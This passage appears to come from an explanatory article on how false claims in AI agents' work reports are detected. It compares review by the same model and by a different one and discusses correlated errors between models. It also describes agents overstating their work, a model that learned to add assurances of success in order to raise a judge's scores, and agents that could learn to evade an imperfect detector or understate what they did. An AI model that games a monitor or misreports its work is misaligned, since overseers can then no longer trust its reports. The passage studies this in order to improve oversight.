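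Self-review might fail partly because the model recognises the work as its own. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a study by Tsui in which 14 open models failed, on average, to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when someone else presented them. If so, a fresh session should help, because the model sees the code without the conversation that produced it. But Song (2026) measured only a small benefit in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, after planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text by Claude Opus 4.6. Review by the same model scored an F1 of 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original session, a difference that could easily be chance.

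Adding a review by a different model seems to help more than adding a second one by the original model. Together, one review from each found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by the original. But the pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap outside model did no better than the original. Song, the study's only author, reports that the records of the same-model reviews are transcriptions without the raw output, so these results need replication.

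Different models can also make the same mistakes. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong on one set of multiple-choice tests, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors. Two reviewers that each miss 40% of false claims would together miss only 16% if their errors were independent, but still 40% if they missed the same claims.

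A reviewer that reads only the work report depends even more on the author's account. "All callers updated; tests pass" reads the same whether it's true or false, so the reviewer can judge only its tone and consistency. FaithDetector avoids this problem by reading the agent's trajectory, and RETRACE avoids it by withholding the issue from the model that describes the patch.

### Training against the detector

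A detector that finds 87% of false claims could also score reports during training, so that agents learn not to make false claims. Yang and colleagues suggest this use but warn that agents may instead learn to evade an imperfect detector. This could happen because a false claim that the detector misses scores as well as a true one.

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 100 false claims and the detector flags 87 of them. Most of the 100 are of a kind it nearly always catches, such as a wrong file count, but it catches only half of the harder ones. After training, the agent makes 60 false claims, all of the harder kind, and the detector flags 30. Flags have fallen by about two thirds, but false claims have fallen by only 40%, and the detector now misses 30 of them instead of 13. Someone who monitored only the number of flags would greatly overestimate the agent's improvement.

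Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a project that trained a model to predict what an agent's tools would return. The model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge model without making the predictions more accurate.

An agent can also avoid being flagged by claiming less. In the tooltip task described earlier, the agent could have said only that it had made some changes. That would be true, but it would hide the six updates it made as well as the seventh it missed.

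Yang and colleagues propose testing any scoring method on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that describes it accurately and one that hedges too much. The code is identical in all three cases, so the task score should stay the same, while the accurate report should get the highest report score. Nobody has yet shown that training on claim-level feedback makes agents' reports more accurate without reducing how much work they finish.
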